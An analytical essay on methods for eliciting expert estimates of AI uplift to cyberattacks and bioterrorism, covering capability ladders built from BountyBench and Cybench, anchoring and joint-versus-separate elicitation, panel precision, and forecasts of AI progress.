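The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had was for OpenAI's o3 model working through a coding tool. It solved five tasks in the hardest mode, in which the AI has to find the weakness for itself. In the researchers' ranking of 47 tasks, from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added the ranks together and looked for the longest unbroken run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks came to no more than that total:

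3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120

They therefore treated the model as one that solves tasks 1 to 14. With three attempts at each task, it had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts had imagined an AI that reliably solves all 14 and usually fails at the rest. The rule gives the model some credit for solving harder tasks, but there is no strong reason to think that it would be as useful to a criminal as the AI the experts imagined.

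The human panel had seen only five of the 47 tasks, so the researchers matched the model to the nearest of those five below number 14. They chose a task that is number 13 in the worked example but number 16 in the paper's table of selected tasks. If the table is right, that task is too hard, and the model belongs one level lower, at task 3. With so few levels, a small ranking error can change which answers count as the estimate for current AI.

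For Cybench, the researchers started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 tasks solved. They assumed that it would have failed the five tasks left out of the test and that the 20 it solved were the easiest. The human panel had been asked about tasks 11 and 24 but none in between, so the researchers rounded the model down to task 11. The panel's estimate for current AI therefore describes a noticeably weaker system. An assessor could instead draw a straight line between the answers for tasks 11 and 24. But if the experts expect a sudden jump between those tasks, the estimate would be too high for a model just below the jump and too low for one just above it.

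### Conditions stated as outcomes

Other studies state what the AI enables people to do, which avoids having to infer its usefulness to attackers from test puzzles. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published two reports of this kind. The bioterrorism report, as Murray and colleagues describe it, supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The other report, on computer worms (programs that spread themselves from machine to machine), supposes that a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could build elite exploits.

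Such conditions are easier to connect with harm than a puzzle's solve time, but the estimator also needs to know how many people could succeed without AI. Among 100 students, a rise of 10 percentage points could take the number who succeed from 1 to 11, which is eleven times as many, or from 40 to 50, which is only a quarter more. The estimator also has to judge how many capable people would want to cause an epidemic and whether they could complete the rest of the attack.

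The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

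A follow-up study found that models had already reached that level on the virology test, years before the median respondent expected it. This makes the original answers harder to interpret. If the experts meant 0.3% to describe the world as it was, and models had already reached that level when they answered, then they gave two different estimates for the same world, as measured by the test. On learning the result, an expert might raise the baseline, or might conclude that doing well on the test means less than it had seemed to, because such models exist and the epidemic hasn't happened. The second response isn't unreasonable, although a year or two without a rare disaster is weak evidence. The result also doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5%, because the test covered only one of the abilities in the question.

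Experts in the study also gave estimates for a scenario in which developers adopted safeguards and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. The median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that the AI abilities had added. This estimate is useful for policy, but it can't replace the with-AI estimate for an attacker who has unrestricted access, because it assumes a model with safeguards and a world with stronger defences.

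The institute has since asked forecasters about hypothetical results of uplift trials. These questions need to distinguish a trial's result from the AI's true effect. A gain of 10 percentage points might be luck in a trial with 20 volunteers but would be hard to dismiss in one with 2,000, so a sensible forecaster would react less to the small trial. The questions should therefore either give the trial's size or say that the AI's true effect is 10 points. They should also ask about a disappointing result, such as no gain, because that is evidence too.

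Questions about future trials allow a simple check. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a planned trial will find a large effect, and would put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 2% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The forecaster's estimate today should then be:

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 0.95%

If the same person says that today's risk is 0.5%, at least one of these figures needs another look.

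Most of these studies estimate the risk of a whole catastrophe, so their results can't be used directly in a chain of attack steps. The 1.5%, for instance, depends on beliefs about how many people would try and how the authorities would respond, as well as on how much the AI helps at each step. But questions about single steps could state the AI's capability in the same way. A panel might be told that AI lets a quarter of attackers complete one step, and then estimate how that group would fare at the next. The panel would have to consider that attackers who got through only because of AI may be less skilled than those who didn't need it.

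### Showing experts the model itself

Critics of SaferAI's method have objected that experts would give better estimates if they had access to the actual model. They would also ask those experts directly how much damage the model will cause, instead of calculating a total from estimates of each step. These are separate proposals, and the first is stronger.

Two test scores leave out most of what an expert would learn by using the model, reading records of its work or seeing how it handles a realistic network. In the pilot, the groups disagreed about what success at a puzzle shows about a model's ability with real malware. Watching the model attempt a task closer to the real one would give them better evidence on that question. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help and that researchers should develop tests that resemble the real task more closely.

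But Murray and colleagues defend the ladder on the grounds that it lets them estimate the risk from abilities no model has yet, which experts can't see demonstrated. A ladder can also be reused. When a new model comes out, the assessor tests it and looks up the answer, whereas experts who had judged a particular model would have to be called back. Experts could also combine the two methods. They could watch the best current model at work and estimate its effect on each step, then use the ladder for stronger models. Comparing their estimates for the current model with the answers at the corresponding level of the ladder would show whether those answers were reasonable.

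The case for asking only about total damage is weaker, because it gives up the advantages of narrow questions described earlier. There is good reason to ask for the total as well as the steps, though. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and a single calculated figure hides this. SaferAI's published studies don't include an experiment in which the same experts answer both ways, so it remains unclear which method gives the more accurate total.

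### When models solve the whole test

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues used scores for current AI of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. These date from October 2025 or earlier, which makes them too old to describe the models of October 2026, and the researchers warned that the BountyBench leaderboard didn't yet include newer models. Cybench scores had been rising fast, so an assessor using the ladder now should get new results before treating its upper levels as hypothetical.

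When a test is saturated, the experts' estimate for its top level can still serve as a minimum for later models, provided that those models have the general ability the experts inferred from the score. If a panel gave an attacker a 60% chance of success with an AI that solves every task, the chance with a stronger AI should be at least 60%, though the test can't show how much higher. A model may lack that general ability despite a perfect score if its developers trained it on the test tasks. The score would then show that the model had learned the answers, and the experts' estimate would no longer apply to it.

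The lower levels are still useful for weaker models. A criminal group may prefer a small model that it can run on its own computers, where no company can monitor it or cut it off, and such a model may solve only half the tasks that the best one does. The test can also separate strong models if the question sets a stricter condition, such as solving the hardest task at the first attempt, within an hour, for less than $10 or without human help. Two models that both score 100% might differ a lot on these measures, which would matter to a group that wants to attack hundreds of companies.

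None of this shows what an AI could do beyond the test. Assessors need harder tasks or one of the other kinds of condition to find that out. When they switch tests, they should ask the same experts about the top level of the old test again. Otherwise, a jump in the estimates could come from the new test or the new panel, even if the AI had not improved.

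## Asking for the two estimates together or separately

After describing the two situations, assessors have to decide whether the same expert should judge both and, if so, whether that expert should see the questions together. These choices can change the reported uplift even if the experts' knowledge is the same.

### Five designs

In joint elicitation, an expert sees both questions on one form and answers them together. They might answer 60% without AI and 75% with it.

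Organisers can also ask the same expert for the baseline and the with-AI estimate at separate sittings, perhaps two weeks apart, without showing the expert the earlier answer. This reduces the first answer's influence on the second, though the expert may still remember it. However, the expert may also change their mind between sittings for reasons unrelated to AI. An expert who reads a report on poor company security in the meantime may raise the second estimate for that reason alone, and the increase will look like uplift.

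With a split panel, the organisers randomly divide the experts into two groups, ask each group for a different one of the two estimates, and subtract one group's average from the other's. No expert estimates the uplift or needs to know that anyone is measuring it.

The organisers can also estimate the without-AI baseline themselves, show it to the experts and ask only for the with-AI estimate.

Researchers can also ask directly how many percentage points the AI would add, or by what factor it would multiply the number of attacks. Each expert then gives one figure, which doesn't show what they would have estimated without the AI. "1.5 times as likely" means 30% to an expert who starts from 20%, and 90% to one who starts from 60%. From 70% it would mean 105%, which is impossible. Ratios are better suited to numbers of attacks, because an expert may have a good idea of how much time AI saves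 a criminal group without knowing how many attacks the group makes in a year.

Differences and ratios are also useful for checking answers from the other designs. Murray and colleagues instructed the language models that stood in for experts to check the ratio of the estimate to the baseline, the difference between them, and whether the final percentage was realistic. Human experts could do the same, and one who finds the rise in percentage points plausible but not the ratio should reconsider their answer.

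### Why pairing gives a more precise answer

Experts differ in how capable they think attackers and defenders are, and this affects both of their estimates. Suppose one expert thinks small companies are fairly hard to break into, and gives an attacker a 50% chance of success without AI and 60% with it. Another thinks they are easy targets and answers 70% and 80%. Both put the uplift at 10 percentage points. If the organisers had asked the first expert only for the baseline and the second only for the with-AI estimate, they would have calculated an uplift of 30 points. If they had swapped the questions, AI would have appeared to lower the attacker's chances by 10 points.

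Pairing removes this kind of disagreement from the result. If W is the with-AI estimate and B is the baseline, the variance of the difference between them is:

Var(W − B) = Var(W) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(W, B)

The covariance, Cov(W, B), is the correlation between the two answers multiplied by both standard deviations. Say that experts' answers to each question have a standard deviation of 0.15, or 15 percentage points, so that each variance is 0.0225. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the difference is:

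0.0225 + 0.0225 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.0225 = 0.009

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.095. If the correlation is zero, as it is when different people answer the two questions, the variance is 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.21.

The next table applies this to a panel of nine, the number of experts in SaferAI's ransomware study. The standard error is roughly how far the panel's average uplift might be from the average for all such experts, just because of who happened to take part. The correlation of 0.5 for two sittings is a guess.

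| Design | Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard error with nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0.8 | 9.5 points | 3 points |
| Two sittings | 0.5 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Split panel (groups of five and four) | 0 | 21 points | 10 points |

If each expert gave only one of the two estimates, a panel would need 90 experts, 45 for each estimate, to be as precise as nine experts who each gave both together. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people to find their nine, so at that rate they would have had to approach about 430 to find 90.

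### An error the whole panel shares

The correlation describes how experts differ from one another, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose an attacker's true chances at some step are 40% without AI and 60% with it, but everyone on the panel overrates criminals' existing skills. Their answers cluster tightly around 60% without AI and 65% with it. The standard error is tiny, but the estimated uplift is 5 points when the true uplift is 20. Adding more experts with the same belief would shrink the standard error further without correcting the estimate.

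An error of exactly the same size in both answers would not change the difference between them. If the correct estimates were 40% and 60% but the panel said 50% and 70%, the uplift would still be 20 points. But the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.5, and the with-AI estimate, which assessors later multiply with those for the other steps, would be 10 points too high. There is also little reason to expect equal errors, because a mistaken belief about criminals' skills is likely to affect the baseline more than the estimate for a group with strong AI.

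### How one answer can distort the other

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People's estimates stayed too close to the number on the wheel, even though it was irrelevant to the question.

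A baseline is at least relevant to the with-AI estimate, so experts have more reason to start from it, and they may stop too soon. Suppose an expert who saw only the with-AI question would say 50%. Having just written 20% for the baseline, the same expert moves up to 40% and stops there, which makes the uplift 20 points instead of 30. (Experts can also anchor on the faults of present AI models, which is a separate problem.)

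Contrast can have the opposite effect, widening the gap between the two estimates. An expert who sees two questions that differ only in the words "with AI" may infer, as with a ladder of test tasks, that the organisers expect different answers. Even an expert who thinks the AI would make no difference may add a few points to avoid seeming careless. The wording can strengthen this impression. When setting a range, the simulated experts had to consider the "minimum demonstrable increase" and the "largest justifiable increase". Murray and colleagues also mentioned possible decreases, but a human expert might well conclude from these phrases that an increase was the normal answer.

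Experts who have to make dozens of estimates may also fall into a habit, such as adding 10 points each time. In the first three steps of the ransomware model, this habit would raise the estimates from 60%, 50% and 70% to 70%, 60% and 80%. The chance of completing all three steps would rise from 21% to about 34%, even though the expert had not considered any step individually.

Habit also complicates the argument for asking for the two estimates together. If every expert always adds 10 points, the correlation between the two answers is 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is zero, which looks like the most precise result possible. A high correlation can therefore come from a consistent view of the world or from a habit of adding the same amount. Organisers can check for this habit by comparing each expert's increases across steps. Experts who know about attacks should give larger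 increases at some steps than at others, and their written reasons should explain why.

Reversing the order of the questions does not remove anchoring. Suppose the expert who would answer 20% for the baseline and 50% with AI, if asked each question alone, moves the second answer a third of the way towards the first. With the baseline first, the answers are 20% and 40%. With the AI question first, they are 50% and then 30% for the baseline. The uplift is 20 points in both cases, so averaging the two orders still gives 20. But if the organisers randomise the order and use only each expert's first answer, they get 20% from one half of the panel and 50% from the other, which gives the full uplift of 30 points.

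### Experiments on joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists have randomly assigned people to see options together or alone, though mostly in studies of prices and preferences. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among those who saw only one, offers were somewhat higher for the smaller, undamaged dictionary, although that difference could have been chance (t = 1.69). The change in the gap between offers from one way of asking to the other was much clearer (t = 4.56).

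Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students couldn't say whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. To test the idea, he asked 112 students what salary they would offer to one or both of two programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a particular computer language, while the other had lower grades and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant. As he predicted, students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the experienced programmer, while those who saw only one offered much more if it was the one with excellent grades. The change was again large relative to its standard error (t = 4.94).

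An experiment by Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, is closer to a capability ladder, because it presents several levels of the same thing. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures together and rated how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. The others saw only one of the figures. These were the average ratings for the three figures above zero:

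| Copies sold | Students who saw all four figures | Students who saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

The gap between selling 80 copies and 240 was 5.2 points for students who saw all the figures and 0.7 for those who saw only one, so seeing the figures together made the difference look about seven times as large. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, repeated this experiment and found the same pattern. It also repeated a second experiment, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias* entry in an online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

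In Hsee and Zhang's theory, people who see one value alone can tell whether it is good or bad but not how good or bad. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences in amount, such as 80 copies against 240, but usually not differences in kind, such as some sales against none. The replication supported this distinction too. Hsee and Zhang also suspect that comparison can shrink a difference in kind when the two values are close together relative to the others on the page.

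Other studies have found similar effects. A 1999 review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and Bazerman describes systematic changes in preference across many experiments. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* covers two experiments in which people's preferred gamble depended on whether they judged the options separately or together.

### How far the results apply to attack estimates

These experiments show that people can answer the same question differently when another appears beside it, but not which way of asking gives better estimates of an attacker's chances. Hsee and Zhang wanted to predict how happy people would be with a single outcome. Judging one option alone was the right standard for that, because someone who has sold 80 books usually experiences only that outcome. An attacker's chance of success doesn't depend on how anyone asks about it, so either set of answers could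 be closer to the truth.

Judging options separately can even produce clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that, when judged separately, a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces was rated more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away, and people recognized this when they saw the two sets side by side. An expert who learns only that an AI can solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team 123 minutes may be like the student considering 10,000 dictionary entries. Without an easier or harder puzzle to compare it with, the expert might give much the same estimate for a weak AI as for a strong one, and a split panel would then understate the uplift.

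The participants and the response scales also differ. Most of the participants were students judging unfamiliar things, whereas a network intrusion specialist has some idea of what a 60% success rate looks like. A 7 on a happiness scale can mean whatever the respondent likes, while a percentage has a fixed meaning. That may make the effect smaller for probabilities, but it probably doesn't remove it, since the effect also appeared when students priced dictionaries in dollars, which have a fixed meaning too.

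If Hsee and Zhang's theory applies here, it suggests that comparing several levels of AI capability is more of a concern than comparing AI with no AI. Having some useful AI instead of none is arguably a difference in kind, while the levels above that differ in amount. Showing five levels on one page could therefore exaggerate the gaps between them. It could also make the gap between no AI and the weakest AI seem smaller, because the two look nearly alike next to a system that solves everything. This is only a conjecture, since nobody in these experiments estimated the chances of a cyberattack.

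Murray and colleagues gave everyone on their ransomware panel the same kind of form, so their results can't show how much the form affected the answers. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to give the two estimates for the same attack step either together or separately. Ideally, an uplift trial would also have measured that step, so that researchers could see which group came closer to the trial's result as well as whether the groups differed.

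### Baselines supplied by the assessor

SaferAI supplied the baseline in both of its studies with human experts. For the ransomware model, the researchers based the figures on statistics, incident reports and case studies. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the figures, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. The panel then estimated the effect of AI.

This saves work, since asking for ten baselines as well would have meant 60 sets of answers from each expert in each round instead of 50. It also ensures that everyone starts from the same evidence. But it works only if the experts accept the supplied figure. Suppose the form gives a baseline of 60%, but an expert believes the chance is 40% without AI and 55% with it. If the expert writes 55%, the organisers will record an uplift of minus 5 points, although the expert thinks AI adds 15. Another expert with the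 same beliefs might add those 15 points to the supplied figure and write 75%, so their answers would differ by 20 points even though they agree.

This may help explain the panel member whose with-AI figure was only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert overlooked the supplied baseline, but the expert might instead have disagreed with it or believed that AI would hinder the attacker. These explanations call for different corrections, and the with-AI estimate alone can't distinguish between them. Also asking what the expert would have estimated without AI would do so.

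Supplied baselines also cause trouble when their ranges come from a different process than the with-AI ranges. For quantities such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the supplied baseline is most likely 10 attacks a year, but could be as few as 5 or as many as 100, which gives a mean of about 24. An expert who thinks AI would increase the number slightly, and who tends to give narrow ranges, answers 12, with a lowest value of 8 and a highest of 18. The mean of that answer is about 12, half the baseline mean, even though the expert raised the most likely value by a fifth. The language models' narrower ranges lowered some of the risk estimates in the same way. Experts who give both the baseline and the estimate with AI are more likely to treat uncertainty consistently.

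### The falsification test

A supplied figure can also be wrong, and experts may accept it too readily. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of their reviewers. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave him the altered model. They warned him that it might contain deliberately false values, but didn't say which or how many.

| Attack step | Original value | False value | Reviewer's response |
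|---|---|---|---|
| Running hostile code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting sensitive files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three values, each time in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The result is encouraging, particularly for the third value, where he rejected a false argument about audit logs because someone has to read them.

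It is weaker evidence on anchoring. The reviewer called the false value of 85% "a little high", though it was 35 points above the original, and suggested 60%, which was still 10 points above it. He might have said 60% whatever he had seen, or the 85% might have raised his estimate. To find out, the researchers would have needed other reviewers to judge the same step with the original value or with none. Unlike ordinary panel members, he also knew he was looking for errors, and the false values were 20 to 65 points from the originals. A baseline wrong by 10 points would be harder to notice and could still distort the uplift.

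One reviewer and three false values are too few to settle the question. Someone who notices such errors only 40% of the time would still catch all three in about 6% of tests, and another reviewer might be less confident or more polite. The published comments cover only the false values, so they don't show how he responded to the nine genuine ones. If he also called several of those a little high, his objections to the false ones would be weaker evidence. A better test would use a dozen or more reviewers, give each a different random set of false values, make some of the errors small and count objections to genuine values.

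Despite their result, Murray and colleagues warn that a finished baseline may pull reviewers' estimates towards it. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then work towards agreement, which would take more work. A simpler precaution is to ask experts for their own baseline, show them the data, let them revise, and only then ask about AI. This is most worthwhile where the data are thin, as in the ransomware model, where the researchers marked the source material for all three of the original values in the table as weak.

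### Choosing a design

For most panels, it is best to have every expert answer both questions in random order, with the second question hidden until the expert has committed to the first answer. This keeps the precision of pairing, and the first answers provide a separate comparison without collecting more answers. With nine experts, that comparison has a standard error of about 10 points, so it would reveal only a large distortion. With 20 experts, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

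If the organisers can recruit around 30 experts, they could set ten aside as a check group. These ten would see only the with-AI question, at one capability level, and would not know there was another. They should stay out of the group discussion because they would hear about the baseline there. The organisers can then compare the check group's average with that of the ten main panel members who answered the same question second. On the earlier assumptions, the standard error of this comparison is about 7 points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could be due to chance.

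It is tempting to split the check group in two and have it produce its own estimate of uplift. Hsee's 1996 paper includes a formula for comparing a difference within the same people with a difference between groups. It adds three variances, each divided by the number of people it comes from: one for the paired differences, and one for each separate group. For 20 paired experts and two groups of five, the standard error is:

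√(0.009/20 + 0.0225/5 + 0.0225/5) ≈ 0.097

That is nearly 10 points, so only a gap of about 19 points or more could be distinguished from chance. With just ten people, it is better to ask them all the same question.

Split panels make sense for large studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk had 68 respondents, and splitting them into two groups of 34 would give a standard error of 3 to 4 points under the assumptions used here. A capability ladder requires more people, because a study that asks each person about only one situation needs one group for the baseline and another for each level. With five levels and 45 experts per group, the study would need 270 people.

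The choice of format also depends on what the estimates are for. A developer who wants to know whether a model adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of success at some step needs a precise difference, and so needs both estimates from each expert. A regulator who wants to know whether an attacker's chance of success exceeds a fixed limit needs the with-AI estimate, and should give more weight to experts who answered that question first or alone. Giving experts the baseline is reasonable if there are good records of how often attackers fail as well as how often they succeed. Asking directly for a ratio is best kept for quantities whose starting level nobody knows.

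Organisers should decide before they see the answers what they will do if the two formats give different results. If the paired answers give an uplift of 20 points and the separate ones give 5, averaging them to 12.5 would hide the disagreement. They should publish both figures and ask the experts to explain how AI would make the step easier. The larger figure is more credible if the experts can name the part of the step that AI helps with, and less credible if they say only that the second number ought to be higher.

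## Experts who judge future AI by the faults of current models

An expert who reads a capability condition usually pictures an AI system they have used. Suppose an intrusion specialist asked a free chatbot last year to adapt some code to an unusual system, and the answer didn't work. She thinks such a tool would raise a criminal group's chance of completing one step from 30% to 33%. She then fills in a questionnaire about an AI that reliably solves problems that take the best human teams hours. She knows this system is better, so she raises her estimate, but only to 42%, an uplift of 12 points over the 30% baseline. Without the memory of the chatbot, she might have said 60%, an uplift of 30 points.

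An expert who judges future AI by the faults of current models is anchoring on her memory of those models rather than on a figure on the form. The organisers can't see or delete this anchor, and they may learn of it only if she writes down her reasons.

### Which faults should lower an estimate

Sometimes the expert's experience of AI is out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the most cited measure of AI progress, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI fails at it more than half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best model of a year ago could handle tasks less than a third as long as the best model can today, and free models are often weaker still.

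Even experts who look up the latest scores can be misled. When Murray and colleagues worked out what current AI could do on Cybench, the public leaderboard still listed o3-mini first, with 22.5%, although the developer's document for Claude Sonnet 4.5 implied a score of at least 48%.

In other cases, the expert judges the AI by a fault that the question rules out. If the question assumes that the AI solves more than 90% of tasks of a certain difficulty, the expert can't justify a lower estimate by saying that AI usually gets such tasks wrong. Refusals are also irrelevant, because the with-AI question assumes that the attacker has an unrestricted model.

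But a system that meets the condition may still have some of the faults of current models. An AI that solves every puzzle in a test may lack information about how a particular company has set up its network, and it may set off alarms by trying one thing after another. These are legitimate reasons for a low estimate, and the organisers should not try to talk experts out of giving one.

The estimate alone doesn't show which of these reasons lies behind it, so the organisers have to ask:

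| Expert's reason for a low estimate | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot I tried invented commands that don't exist." | Ask which model it was and when, then show results from a current one |
| "It refuses requests like this." | Explain that the question assumes an unrestricted model |
| "It gets problems this hard wrong." | Point to the capability condition and ask for a new estimate |
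| "It can't know how this company has set up its network." | Keep the estimate, because the condition doesn't contradict it |

### The forecasts in the 2025 biorisk study

In its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts when AI would gain the abilities described in its questions. Most thought this would probably happen between 2030 and 2040.

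One of the abilities was to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the test of laboratory problems mentioned earlier. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. Because experts expected this ability to increase risk greatly, the researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how human teams and current models performed. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. They thought models had probably also reached a second threshold, for long written answers to questions about creating biological threats. They did not say the same of harder conditions in the study, such as AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

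SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that each virologist answered test questions chosen to match their own expertise, and that on average they got 22.1% right. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33.6%, which put it at the 75th percentile. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before o3 matched the best team.

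Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The generalist forecasters, invited for their record in geopolitical forecasting, also expected the abilities to take until about 2030. Both groups underestimated AI, but their forecasts don't show why. Some participants may have remembered an old chatbot's mistakes, while others may have known how good the models were but expected progress to slow near the level of the best humans.

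### What a wrong date says about a risk estimate

Like the forecasts about future uplift trials, a forecast of risk combines two judgments, the chance that AI gains an ability and the effect if it does. Suppose an expert gives AI a 5% chance of reaching some threshold by early 2026. The expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 2% if AI reaches it and 0.2% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is then:

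0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%

If AI does reach the threshold, either the expert's 5% estimate was too low or something unlikely happened. The 2% estimate, which assumes AI reaches the threshold, could still be right. Someone who thinks snow in October is very unlikely may still know how many trains it would stop. The overall forecast should then rise from 0.29% to 2%, unless the expert has a reason to change the conditional estimate too.

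The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* separated the question of when models would gain an ability from the question of how much risk would follow. According to its summary, it asked participants to estimate the risk in 2028 if models achieved certain results in the first quarter of 2026. Participants had to assume the results would come by then, even if they expected them later.

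A badly wrong date is still a reason to ask the expert again. Someone who expected an ability to arrive in the 2030s may have imagined an AI that could also plan experiments and run laboratory equipment. The model that reached the threshold in 2025 could do much less. If the expert had the more capable system in mind, their conditional estimate was too high, even though they underestimated how soon AI would gain the ability.

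### Reasons the cyber experts gave

If experts often anchored on current faults, their written reasons should contain some examples. The clearest example in the March 2025 pilot by Murray and colleagues comes from an expert in the lower of the two groups, who was considering an AI that could solve a problem that took the fastest human team just over four hours. The expert admitted that they couldn't have solved it in that time, "but building LLM tools is still hard", and answered 35%, then lowered this to 33%. The remark may describe a temporary fault, since better models may need less specialised software around them. It may also be a sound judgment about criminals, many of whom would struggle to build such software.

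Another participant used evidence about current AI correctly. This expert noted that existing models could probably already solve the easiest task, so any large benefit to attackers should have started to show in the real world. The argument works because AI had already reached the level of capability in question. The same argument would not justify lowering the estimate for the hardest task.

The ransomware panel's objections mostly concerned obstacles that better AI wouldn't remove. Some experts said law enforcement has professional negotiators who would far outperform AI. Others said criminals had already refined ransomware through about ten years of trial and error, which left less to improve. Experts also argued that success at gaining higher privileges depends mainly on how the victim has configured its systems. The objection closest to anchoring on current models was a doubt that AI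 could surpass skilled humans at moving between machines. Other panel members replied that the hardest test tasks would take a person hours.

So the human panel provides little evidence of this error. But the published reasons summarize a group discussion, and people don't always know which memory their first figure came from.

Current faults came up more often in the answers of the language models that stood in for experts than in those of the human experts. The models' answers about breaking into the network mentioned "frequent errors requiring human intervention", and their answers about the number of attacks mentioned that people would have to check the AI's output. Errors are consistent with the lower levels of the capability ladder, where the AI usually fails at harder tasks, but they are a weaker objection at the top. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number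 of attacks were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. This may be because a language model learns about AI largely from text about older models, but Murray and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of AI experts and generalist forecasters every month. Between November and December 2025, it asked them about a test of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute warns that the problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between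 them, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

In April and May 2026, the panel again forecast METR's results for the rest of the year, this time for the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

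That forecast was not yet wrong, but AI had made most of the expected progress with more than seven months to go. The same experts gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. If this measure also doubled every seven months from its May value, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The trend may not continue, and the seven-month figure comes from tasks that models complete half the time. Still, an expert who expects 2030 should be able to explain why progress would slow.

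Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. In a 2025 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on test scores, though too low on AI companies' revenue. People who choose to answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, so they may have had fewer outdated impressions of it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that most forecasters overestimated how much practical help AI would give novices in a laboratory. Raising every estimate to correct for pessimism would have made those forecasts worse.

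### A record to show the experts

A short record of recent results gives everyone on a panel the same starting point. For each result it should state the date, the model and what the test leaves out. These are some examples:

| Measure | Result | Date | What the result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks completed 80% of the time | Tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes | May 2026 | Ability outside software and research engineering |
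| Cybench, by difficulty | About 99% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 14% of hard ones | October 2025 | Ability to carry out a whole attack on a defended network |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists in their own fields | April 2025 | Ability to help someone complete a whole biological project |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 48.3% to 61%, against an expert reference of 31% | 2026 | Whether a user could carry out the advice |

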